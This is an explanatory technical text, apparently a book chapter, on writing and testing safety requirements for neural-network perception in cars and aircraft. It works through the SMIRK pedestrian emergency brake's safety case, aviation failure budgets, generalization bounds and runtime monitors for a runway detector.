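Katz and colleagues could write "directly ahead" as −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 because the intruder's direction is one of the network's inputs. An image classifier has no such input for the presence of a pedestrian. The largest network in the competition receives 150,528 numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point in the picture. A pedestrian can appear anywhere in the frame, in light or dark clothes, so pixel ranges wide enough to include every picture of a pedestrian would also include almost every picture without one. A more complicated formula might separate the two, but it would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector and would make the network unnecessary.

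Most of the competition's image problems avoid the definition by requiring only local robustness around a picture that already has a label. For one network in the difficult set, each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. The network classified 84% of the unchanged test pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stayed correct under every permitted change for only 66%. For a similar network with a permitted change of 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Even if every proof succeeded, the proofs would cover only small changes to the chosen pictures, not a picture of a new pedestrian in a new street.

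Some problems involve physically meaningful changes, but the changes are tiny or the networks are simplified. One set covers movements of an indoor camera, some as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another requires an object detector to keep finding the same object when the pixels change slightly. The detector is based on YOLO, but it has a much smaller network at its core and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels.

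A more ambitious approach adds a generator, a network that draws the pictures. In one set of problems, the generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and another network estimates that distance from the picture. The verifier can then work with a range of distances instead of ranges of pixel values, much as it does for ACAS Xu. In principle, engineers could do the same for pedestrians in fog. But the proof would cover only the pictures the generator can draw, and the engineers would have to test whether those include the pedestrians a real camera sees.

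## Written requirements for a pedestrian emergency brake

Nobody can define "pedestrian" as a range of pixel values, so the makers of a pedestrian detector depend mostly on tests. They have to decide what to test and which scores are good enough, and public examples of those decisions are rare. One comes from Sweden, where a group of research institutes and engineering companies built SMIRK, an emergency brake for a simulated car. They released its code, data and a full safety case for its learned component. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) explain each decision and insist that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

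SMIRK combines a radar with a camera. The radar tracks objects ahead, and the software estimates the time to collision. When this falls below four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject implausible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

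### From the hazard to the numbers

The developers began with two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that isn't one, which they call ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian carries a high risk of death, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. The system safety requirement covers both hazards by requiring SMIRK to start emergency braking "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

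The developers split this into two requirements on the learned component. It must identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under four seconds, and it must reject objects that don't resemble the training data. The four seconds come from an earlier research system, PeVi, and the developers checked the figure against braking distances at different speeds. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in that time, which is close to the 80-metre range in most of the detailed requirements:

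| Subject | Requirement | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy | A worked example in the AMLAS guidance |
| Misses | Miss at most 7% within 50 m | Inspired by a 2019 study of network monitors |
| False alarms | At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | The same 2019 study |
| Consecutive misses | In 99% of five-image sequences, miss a pedestrian within 80 m in no more than one image | Adapted from a 2020 study of pedestrian crossings |
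| Position | Place pedestrians within 80 m to within 50 cm | The same 2020 study |
| Speed | Process at least 10 images a second | Faster processing would barely shorten the braking distance |

None of these figures comes from an estimate of how many deaths or needless stops would be acceptable. The 93% is an illustration from a guidance document, and the developers defend it with their own feasibility study and system tests. Nobody could calculate an accident rate from the six requirements, even for a detector that met them all.

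The strictest requirement is also hard to identify from the percentages. If the detector missed 7% of images at random, about 4.2% of five-image sequences would contain two or more misses, but the limit is 1%. To stay within that limit, a detector with random misses could miss only about 3.3% of images. Real misses tend to cluster, so the true allowance is even smaller.

### The six stages of AMLAS

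The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which system safety requirements the learned component has to meet. In SMIRK's case, it has to deal with both hazards.
2. **Requirements.** They turn these into requirements on the model's performance and robustness. Reviewers who inspected SMIRK's draft added that the detector must find pedestrians whatever their size or appearance in the picture.
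3. **Data.** They specify what the data must contain and produce separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Model learning.** They train the model, record their choices and check the result on the internal test data.
5. **Verification.** They test the model on data that played no part in its development. Engineers from a different company, who had not helped to build the detector, led this work for SMIRK.
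6. **Deployment.** They put the model into the complete system and test it in realistic scenarios.

AMLAS prescribes 34 documents, and its stages end in written arguments that together form the safety case. For example, the claim that the detector meets its requirements rests on smaller claims about the test results, the test data and the testers' independence, and each smaller claim refers to a document. AMLAS doesn't supply the numbers, and it assumes that the system safety requirements are correct, because earlier safety work is supposed to establish that.

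### How the operating conditions shape the data

SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h in clear daylight, on clearly marked single-lane country roads through open green fields, with no other traffic and no dirt on the sensors. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The requirements also exclude people sitting or lying on the road. The safety case does not cover fog, dusk or two people crossing together.

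The developers derived 20 data requirements from these limits, under the headings relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. No image may contain two pedestrians, because the ODD allows only one. The images must show people at every pace from standing to running, because the ODD allows pedestrian speeds up to 15 km/h. The distances to pedestrians must range from 10 to 100 metres, and the box marking each pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than necessary. For balance, the developers started from Swedish road deaths, in which 57% of the pedestrians killed were adult men, and then increased the share of women to reduce possible bias.

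The simulator's catalogue provided eight human figures, and the developers scripted 616 scenarios for each, varying the speed, direction and distance. They added 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders to represent objects that should not trigger the brake. They trained the detector on two men, one woman and the cylinder. The verification data contained a woman in business clothes, a boy, a male construction worker, the cube and the pyramid. This split is a fair way to avoid testing the detector on figures it has already seen. But the 208,884 verification images show only three people, in 1,848 scenarios, so they amount to far fewer independent trials.

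The simulator also makes it easier to stay within the ODD than any real road would. Apart from moving clouds, nothing appears unless a developer scripts it, and Borg and colleagues admit that this leaves very little variety among non-pedestrian objects. They gave all pedestrians the same radar signature and all shapes the same simple spherical one, and they acknowledge that more elaborate signatures might have changed the system test results. Some of them had previously found that very similar scenarios could produce considerably different results in two simulators.

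### Rejecting unfamiliar objects

The second network is an autoencoder, which performs OOD detection. Its first half compresses a picture by about 97%, and its second half rebuilds the picture from the compressed version. It learned from the training pictures, so it should rebuild familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK computes the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pictures, and rejects the object if it exceeds 0.004.

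At first the developers gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This showed promise for detecting that the car had left its ODD, for example at nightfall or in heavy fog, but a cone in the road changed too little of the image to stand out. They therefore switched to the area around the detected object, stretched to the average proportions of a pedestrian. This made the check useful against ghost braking, but they lost the promising way to detect ODD exits. The check was also unreliable at close range, so it runs only for objects at least 10 metres away. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps treating that object as an anomaly.

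When the autoencoder rejects a detection, SMIRK doesn't brake and leaves the car to the driver. The autoencoder can therefore prevent ghost braking, but it cannot recover a pedestrian the detector missed, and every pedestrian it wrongly rejects is an extra miss.

### What the tests found

These are the results on the verification data:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
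| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone failed the false-alarm requirement, and its false-alarm rate had been even higher on the internal test data, at 0.42%. The developers had set its confidence threshold to meet the 0.1% limit on development data in which the only misleading objects were cylinders. The internal test data contained cones and spheres, and the threshold no longer kept false alarms within the limit. With the autoencoder, SMIRK rejected every basic shape and met the limit easily.

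In the last row, the written requirement allows 1% of sequences to contain two or more misses, but the results use a limit of 3%. The verification report lists the requirement as met. Under the 1% limit, the complete component failed, and the detector without the autoencoder would have passed. Adding the autoencoder brought false alarms within their limit but raised the share of sequences with two or more misses above 1%.

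The system met the remaining requirements. Its largest position error was 12.8 cm, and it took at most 51.6 milliseconds to process an image. The required rate of 10 images a second allows 100 milliseconds.

The false-alarm figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. False positives include any case in which the predicted and true boxes overlap by less than half of the area they cover together. Many of the "false alarms" were therefore real children in badly drawn boxes, for whom braking would have been right. The percentage is also calculated over all images, and about 96% of those within 80 metres contain a pedestrian, so a different mix of images would change the figure even if the detector stayed the same. Roughly half of the detector's 330 false positives were pyramids, which means it mistook a shape for a person in nearly 3% of the images that had no pedestrian.

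Averages also conceal weak spots, so the testers divided the verification data into slices. The shares below follow from their counts, taking only images that contain a pedestrian:

| Slice | Images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distances | 202,712 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Under 50 m | 86,856 | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 m | 65,330 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Running | 56,846 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
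| Walking | 145,866 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Partly outside the picture | 1,031 | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Men | 67,609 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Women | 67,569 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Children | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The high figure for children comes almost entirely from distances over 80 metres, which are outside the range of the requirements. Within 80 metres, SMIRK missed 0.6% of children. It did worst on pedestrians entering or leaving the picture, missing more than a fifth of them, but they make up only 0.5% of the pedestrian images, so they barely affect the average. No requirement sets a separate limit for them.

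The developers then tested the complete system on 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, speed, position and direction, chosen so that every pair of values appeared at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 tests and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian who started 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit her at 15.99 metres per second. Hard braking would have taken several metres per second off a real car's speed before the impact, so the short distance doesn't seem to explain why the car barely slowed. Both tests still counted as passes because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid the collision.

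SMIRK also passed when the developers repeated the scenarios with small random changes, and it never braked for a basic shape. In total, it braked in all 50 pedestrian runs. Even if these runs had been independent samples from real use, they would only show that the failure rate was below about 6%.

### Moving the rejection threshold

Within 80 metres, the autoencoder removed 307 false positives from the verification data but added 2,762 missed images, about nine for each false positive removed. On the internal test data, it had removed 431 false positives and added 20 misses. The extra misses in the verification data all occurred within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were in the "men" slice. The only man in the verification data was the construction worker. Nobody in the training data wore work clothes, which may be why the autoencoder treated him as an outlier.

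A higher threshold would reject fewer people and let more objects through. Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector reports a pedestrian 1,000 times, and that 900 of these are people and 100 are objects:

| Threshold | People rejected | Objects accepted | Missed pedestrians | Ghost brakings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 1% | 72 | 1 |
| Middle | 3% | 5% | 27 | 5 |
| High | 1% | 40% | 9 | 40 |

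Moving from the middle threshold to the high one prevents 18 misses and causes 35 ghost brakings. The move is worthwhile if a missed pedestrian is more than about twice as bad as a ghost braking. If only 100 of the reports were of people and 900 were of objects, the same move would prevent two misses and cause 315 ghost brakings, so a miss would have to be more than 150 times as bad as a ghost braking to justify it. The best threshold therefore depends on the operational profile as well as the harm done by each error.

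SMIRK's developers set the threshold so that the number of rejected images in their validation data roughly equalled the number of cylinders. They don't discuss that this rule makes rejected pedestrians and accepted cylinders about equally common. If there are k cylinders and SMIRK rejects k images, each rejected pedestrian leaves one cylinder accepted. The rule therefore gives equal weight to a missed pedestrian and a ghost braking, but the hazard analysis rates them differently for both severity and the driver's control. The rule also relied on very few examples. Cylinders appear in 0.23% of the development data, which would be about 64 of the 27,843 validation images.

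### Attaching conditions to each requirement

SMIRK's robustness requirements are vaguer than its performance requirements. The detector must work in "all situations" within the ODD and find upright pedestrians regardless of their pose, size and appearance. A tester cannot tell when such a requirement has been tested enough. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every performance requirement an explicit set of operating conditions, abbreviated POD. One POD might specify an undamaged camera and another the same camera with a lightly scratched lens. The detector would have to meet the same performance requirement in each.

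To find the conditions, they start from a published list of 30 things that can degrade a car's camera and keep those that change the brightness or position of pixels. They give each factor a few states, such as none, low or high for scratches. They then list the combinations of these states and remove those that cannot occur. Engineers can use the resulting situation coverage grid to see which combinations have a requirement. Coverage is complete when the PODs together span all the intended operating conditions.

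The proposal has grids for five groups of factors: manufacture (72 rows), ageing (36), use (108), environment (12) and interaction with the rest of the car (24). If engineers keep the grids separate, there are 252 situations, and showing 99% success in each would take about 75,600 trials without a failure. But separate grids leave out combinations such as an aged lens in poor light. Combining one row from each grid in every possible way gives about 81 million situations, which would take about 24 billion trials. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical situations to future work.

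Some of the states also have circular definitions. Scratching is "low" if the AI can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs object detection, so any detector would meet its requirement for low scratching by definition. The definitions need a measure that doesn't depend on the detector's performance, such as the share of the lens that is scratched.

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use human perception to decide how much change to a picture a vision system must tolerate. They rate changes on a scale from 0, for changes that people cannot see or that improve the picture, to 1. About 2,000 people saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether they contained a car. The researchers altered the pictures in eight ways, including frost, blur and noise, and found the level at which people's answers became significantly worse. For frost, people's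 accuracy held steady up to 0.84, so a vision system's accuracy should not drop at any level up to 0.84 either. A second form of the requirement needs no correct labels, because it only compares the system's answers before and after the change. People's answers stayed consistent up to 0.91 for frost.

The test for passing is very strict. Adding noise to pictures reduced the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet50, by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61. Passing required 95% confidence that accuracy had not fallen at all. The upper limit on the fall was about 1.5 points, so the network failed, even though the result is too uncertain to show that noise harmed it. A network that performed exactly as well with noise as without would fail this test about 95% of the time, so engineers would have to allow a small fall in accuracy.

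The limits don't transfer from one kind of picture to another. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on one set of photographs and 0.61 on another with much lower resolution. So a pedestrian brake would need its own experiment, with pictures like those from its camera. The human benchmark also exempts conditions in which people cannot see, which is where an emergency brake might be most useful.

### Tracing the numbers from the hazard

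Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, attempt what SMIRK's developers did not, which is to derive the detector's figures from an acceptable accident rate. Their example is a function that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on an American highway. The car is 1.8 metres wide, the lane is 3.7 metres wide, and the speed is 31 metres per second. The requirements become more specific at each level:

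- The car must stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour.
- The estimate of its sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
- The lane detector must have an accuracy of at least 0.889. It must find more than 91% of the lane markings (its recall), and more than 99.5% of its detections must be real markings (its precision).
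- For correct detections, the mean squared position error must be below 0.66 metres.

Testers can check the last two items with a modest set of images. Supporting the first would take about 300 million failure-free hours, so the safety argument depends mostly on the steps between the first item and the last two. Shahbeigi and colleagues give a reason for each step but leave the full derivations to later work. Some of the reasons are unsound as published. The researchers assume that errors grow by a factor of 1.05 from frame to frame, require the total over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and conclude that up to 2.7% of frames may be wrong. Taken literally, 5% growth per frame would multiply the starting value by about 1,000, so that value would have to be below 10⁻¹². They then relax the required accuracy from 0.973 to 0.889, citing other safeguards and validation results without giving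 a calculation.

The position requirement has a simpler problem with its units. Mean squared error is measured in square metres, so a value of 0.66 corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which exceeds the 0.66-metre limit the requirement was supposed to enforce. A reader can find such mistakes only because the requirements are traceable, and can't check SMIRK's 93% in the same way because no reasoning is given for it.

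The lane-centring study's treatment of systematic failures, in which the same input causes an error every time, applies to any detector. A low average error rate does not protect the car when it meets such an input, so the developers must remove any reproducible failure they find in validation and repeat the safety process.

### What practitioners say about data and monitors

Engineers in industry also have trouble writing such requirements. For *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who develop safety-critical machine learning, mainly for cars and telecommunications. One recalled an instruction to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what it meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Interviewees said the ODD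 should determine such proportions but was often unclear itself. They found little help in the automotive standard ISO 26262, which deals with failure rates for hardware but takes a purely process-based approach to software.

The interviewees' complaints about runtime monitors match SMIRK's results. One said that passing a model's output through a second check lowers the rate of correct detections, as the autoencoder did in SMIRK. The same person said that a car has little computing power to spare for monitoring, and that a supplier's refusal to explain how its model worked made the model's failures hard to predict. Another objected that companies now rely on the monitor for safety when they should rely on both the monitor and the model. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the two, which might also allow a lighter monitor. Ten interviews cannot show how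 common these problems are, especially since the companies' contacts suggested whom to interview.

### Conditions that nobody listed

The main objection to all these methods is that a list of conditions covers only what someone thought to include. The camera grid's list of factors, for example, omits reflections that make objects appear twice, and the method removes factors that only slow the camera or make it drop images. Dropped images would matter for SMIRK's requirements on processing speed and on misses over consecutive images, but full coverage of the grid would not test their effect.

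Some practices partly address this problem. Reviewers can correct a written list, as SMIRK's inspectors did when they added size and appearance. In the lane-centring study, Shahbeigi and colleagues require engineers to revise the conditions and the requirements whenever they discover a new factor that affects the model, and to record the factors they dismissed. Rahimi (2019), in *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, suggests building a widely accepted benchmark for concepts such as "pedestrian" and using it to find gaps in the data and the model. Borg and colleagues plan to add automated searches for scenarios that make SMIRK fail, which could uncover combinations that no engineer would have chosen. But a search can vary only what the simulator offers, so it wouldn't find a failure caused by wet roads, for example, if the simulator had none.

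The objection therefore defeats any claim that a list is complete, but it doesn't make lists useless. One of SMIRK's most serious weaknesses involved a pedestrian its developers had listed. The construction worker, a male figure dressed for roadwork, was in their catalogue and their verification data. They reported his results under "men", and their log of erroneous behaviour mentions partly visible pedestrians, distant children and the autoencoder's trouble at close range, but not him. A separate slice for each human figure would have shown that the autoencoder was rejecting him.

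## Model requirements and runtime monitors for cameras on aircraft

SMIRK's developers took most of their figures from guidance documents and earlier studies. Civil aviation has a more systematic procedure. Engineers conduct a safety assessment to set a quantitative safety objective for each aircraft function. This is an upper limit on how often the function may fail, and it is stricter when failure would do more harm. They then divide the limit among the parts of the system. So far they have done this only for hardware. For software, aviation standards require a more rigorous development process when failure would do more harm, but they don't assign a failure probability.

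Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects regulators to demand both a rigorous process and a failure limit for learned components. His worked example uses the permitted failure rate of a cockpit warning to derive the share of images that a neural network may get wrong.

### From a safety objective to a share of images

The system warns pilots who are about to taxi into a restricted area of an airport. A network searches images from a forward-facing camera for the "No Entry" signs that mark such areas. The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the warning is only a second layer of protection. A failure of the system counts as "minor", the class for a slight loss of safety margin or a slight increase in workload. A minor failure may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours on average.

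A fault tree, a diagram of the faults that can combine to cause a failure, divides this limit among the parts. The learned component, which includes the network and the software that prepares its images and interprets its outputs, has a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai assumes an aircraft encounters two signs per flight and halves this limit, so the component may miss at most one sign in 5,000 (2 × 10⁻⁴).

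The component judges each sign from 12 images, a number that depends on how the aircraft moves. The network has to detect signs up to 85 metres away. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 metres a second, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, so the component would need about ten images a second to get 12.

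If the network finds the sign in at least six of the 12 images, the component reports it. The component therefore misses a sign when the network misses it in seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At p = 0.124 the result is 2 × 10⁻⁴, exactly the limit. At p = 0.1 it is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

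These two values of p become requirements on the network. A trained network always gives the same answer to the same image, so its failure probability depends only on which images it receives. Machine learning researchers call this failure probability the generalization error, and it equals the probability that the operational profile assigns to the failure region. Pai requires a generalization error of at most 12.4% in use. Nobody can measure that directly, so he also requires the network to miss at most 10% of the signs in a representative set of test images.

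Another of his requirements, which limits the "miss ratio" (the proportion of missed images in a sequence) to 0.187, is harder to interpret. The limit is the average at p = 0.1 plus one standard deviation. It would allow two misses in 12 images, although the component tolerates six. A network that misses each image independently with probability 0.1 would exceed the limit in about 11% of sequences, so it can't be meant to apply to every sequence.

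The calculation also doesn't fully justify requiring six detections. Pai considers thresholds from five to seven, and the permitted miss rate per image falls from about 18% at five to 9% at seven. On this calculation alone, the best rule would be to accept a single detection, because the component would then almost never miss a sign. The reason to require more is to avoid false warnings, but Pai leaves those for later work and says the present requirements are too optimistic as a result.

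### Twelve pictures of the same sign

According to the formula, a component whose network misses one image in ten misses one sign in 20,000. This improvement depends on treating the images as independent, but they are 12 views of the same sign taken within about a second.

Suppose one sign in ten is faded and the network has never learned to recognise faded signs. It misses 10% of images, as permitted, but these include all 12 images of every faded sign, so the component misses 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Under the formula, a network that misses 1.6% of images would also satisfy a limit a million times stricter than Pai's, which is hard to believe of any camera system.

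Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that engineers may still assume independence when they write the requirements, as long as testers verify all of them, including the limit on missed signs, with realistic sequences. This is reasonable, but it means that meeting the 10% figure doesn't show that the component meets its safety objective. Testers would have to check the limit on missed signs directly. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a miss, which is a large but not impossible number.

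### Robustness failures and other errors

Pai assumes that the camera works properly, that nothing else in the scene resembles a sign, that no data are corrupted on the way, and that the software preparing the images adds nothing misleading. These assumptions exclude most of the conditions that a robustness requirement would cover. For later work, he proposes to divide the generalization error R into two parts:

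R = R(robustness) + R(other)

The first part covers failures on disturbed or abnormal inputs, and the second covers failures on ordinary inputs that were not in the network's training data. Researchers usually measure the two separately. Pai argues that both should count towards the same limit because either can cause a missed warning. He also argues that the operational design domain (ODD) description should include abnormal inputs. He doesn't yet say how large each part should be.

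As an invented example of the division, suppose rain on the lens affects 5% of images, and the network misses the sign in 60% of those and in 9% of the rest. Robustness failures then contribute 0.05 × 0.6 = 3 percentage points and other errors 0.95 × 0.09 = 8.6, for a total of 11.6%, which is within the 12.4% limit.

But rain stays on a lens for longer than one image. If rain affects 5% of approaches, and each image in those approaches has a 60% chance of a miss, the component misses the sign in about two-thirds of those approaches. That is 3.3% of all signs, more than 160 times the limit. Engineers who divide the error this way need to set the robustness part per approach, because an average over images hides how failures cluster within approaches.

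### Why generalization bounds are too loose

The 10% and 12.4% figures leave a margin for the difference between test results and actual use. Pai calculates the necessary number of test images with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard generalization bound, meaning a mathematical limit on how far a measured error rate is likely to be from the true one. For n independent images and a tolerance ε,

P(measured and true error rates differ by more than ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

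To keep this probability below δ, testers need n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). Pai sets δ to 0.001 and ε to 0.012, half the margin between his two figures, and gets 26,393 images.

That number is manageable because the tolerance is more than one percentage point. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of images, so a tolerance of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the size of the limit on missed signs, would require 95 million independent samples, and one in a billion would require about 4 × 10¹⁸. The inequality requires so many because it has to hold for every possible error rate, including 50%, where test results vary most, and results vary much less when failures are rare. Pai points out that other methods need fewer images, and for his own example the usual normal approximation gives about 6,800.

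Better mathematics can help only so much, because no bound based only on counting right and wrong answers can improve on the 3/n rule. Verifying a target failure rate of one in a billion would still take three billion trials without a failure.

Pai suggests that the same formula can give the size of the training set, which is doubtful. The formula applies to a network fixed before anyone looked at the data, but training selects a network that does well on those images. The standard correction multiplies the right-hand side by the number of networks that training could have selected. A small network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so the corrected formula gives a training set of about 77 billion images. Tighter bounds exist, but they also assume that the data represent the conditions of use, and a change of airport or weather can invalidate that assumption.

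### Three kinds of runtime monitor

If engineers can't show that a network fails rarely enough, they can try to catch its failures during use. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide runtime monitors into three kinds according to what they examine:

- An **ODD monitor** checks whether the system is within its intended operating conditions. It often uses other sensors, such as satellite navigation, and follows fixed rules that engineers can verify.
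- An **out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor** compares the input with the training data. It looks for images that belong to the ODD but differ from what the network saw in training.
- An **out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor** examines the network's internal values, confidence or output for signs that this particular answer is wrong.

A network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one, so the second and third kinds can flag different images. Under this scheme, SMIRK's autoencoder is an OOD monitor, but many published "OOD detectors" would count as OMS monitors because they read the network's internal values. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses "OOD detection" for nearly all of these techniques, so engineers comparing published results have to check which meaning each study uses.

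### Finding the runway during landing

Dario and colleagues tried all three kinds on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. A later step, which they did not test, would calculate the aircraft's position from the runway's position in the picture.

The operational design domain (ODD) is limited to one fully visible, clearly marked runway in clear daylight. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, on a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and within set limits on its sideways position, roll, pitch and yaw. The images are synthetic views from Google Earth Studio, taken from LARD, a public dataset of landing images. The researchers kept only the 64% of the 12,212 training images that were within these position and angle limits. They divided these by runway, using 22 runways for training and five for validation, because images of the same runway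 are too similar to put in both sets.

The network is YOLOv5-n, a small version of the detector used in SMIRK. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles but has no information about weather or light. The OOD monitor measures each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and number of edges, and rejects the picture if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. The OMS monitor records the values in the network's last layer when the network detects a runway correctly, sorts them into groups and puts a box around each group. In use, it rejects a detection whose values fall outside every box.

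The main test used 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 new runways. An answer was wrong if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. In this table, the first three columns of figures are percentages of all pictures, and the last follows from them:

| Monitors | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Wrong share of accepted answers |
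|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The network found 78.1% of the runways, and every picture contained exactly one, so at least 21.9% of its answers should have been wrong, but the reported share is 20.2%.

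Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together reject about half of the wrong answers. But the monitors also reject 39% of the pictures that the network got right, which is 31.1% of all pictures. Of the answers that get through, 17.7% are still wrong, only slightly lower than the share without monitors. Rejecting the same number of pictures at random would have let through wrong answers in 12.0% of all pictures, compared with 10.5% for the three monitors. The OMS monitor distinguished wrong answers from right ones best, and adding the OOD monitor to the other two did not improve the result in the last column.

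This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which should reject any picture taken when the aircraft is outside its permitted conditions, even if the network happens to be right. The researchers conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

The second test used pictures altered with brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The ODD monitor could not help because the recorded positions stayed the same. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of pictures. The OOD monitor caught all of these errors, but only because it rejected every picture. Medium frosted blur raised the network's error rate to 38.6%, but the OOD monitor rejected only 19% of those pictures, about the same share as when they were unaltered, and missed most of the errors.

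### The arithmetic of a model and its monitor

A failure goes undetected when the model fails and the monitor misses it:

undetected failure rate = model's failure rate × share of those failures that the monitor misses.

In the runway test, the network's error rate was 20.2% and the three monitors together missed 52% of its errors, so the undetected error rate was 20.2% × 0.52 = 10.5%. Monitoring appears to help much more in a better system. If a model fails on one image in 1,000 and its monitor misses one failure in 100, one image in 100,000 produces an undetected failure.

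The second factor has to be the monitor's miss rate on this model's failures. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of failures in ordinary pictures but 50% in haze, because haze hides details that both the model and the monitor rely on. If a fifth of the model's failures happen in haze, the monitor misses 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8% of them. The undetected failure rate is then about 1.1 in 10,000, 11 times the earlier figure. Making the monitor perfect in ordinary pictures would barely help, because the rate of undetected failures in haze alone is one in 10,000. If all the model's failures happened in haze, the undetected failure rate would be one in 2,000, half the model's failure rate.

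Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem for several versions of one program. In the runway test, the OMS monitor had this problem when noise was added to the pictures. It caught 20% of the network's errors on unaltered pictures but only 6% with the strongest noise, when the network made four times as many errors. Dario and colleagues explain that such a monitor is sensitive to whatever disturbs the network it monitors. Another possible reason is that it checks the network's detections, so it may have nothing to check when the network finds no runway. Noise is an extreme case, though. With the strongest brightness change, the monitor caught 34% of the errors, more than on unaltered pictures.

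A separate monitor might share fewer failures with the model. Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which are part of the model, from wrappers, which run a second algorithm around it. Filters need less computation, but their performance depends closely on the model's. A wrapper can still share the model's failures if it uses the same hazy image. An ODD monitor based on satellite navigation avoids this weakness, but it can't detect the haze.

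Engineers can measure how often the monitor misses the model's failures only by collecting such failures. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1% of them, they need about 300 independent failures, all caught by the monitor. A model that fails once in 1,000 images produces that many in about 300,000 images, and the test takes longer if the model fails less often.

### False alarms, delay and computing power

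The requirement for a monitor needs to limit false alarms as well as missed failures, because a monitor that rejects everything never misses a failure. Hodge and colleagues recommend stating both rates as numbers instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The limit on false alarms has to be strict when failures are rare. If a model fails once in 1,000 images and the monitor catches nearly all the failures but also rejects 1% of correct answers, it raises about ten false alarms for every failure it catches. Hodge and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms slow a system down and make operators distrust it.

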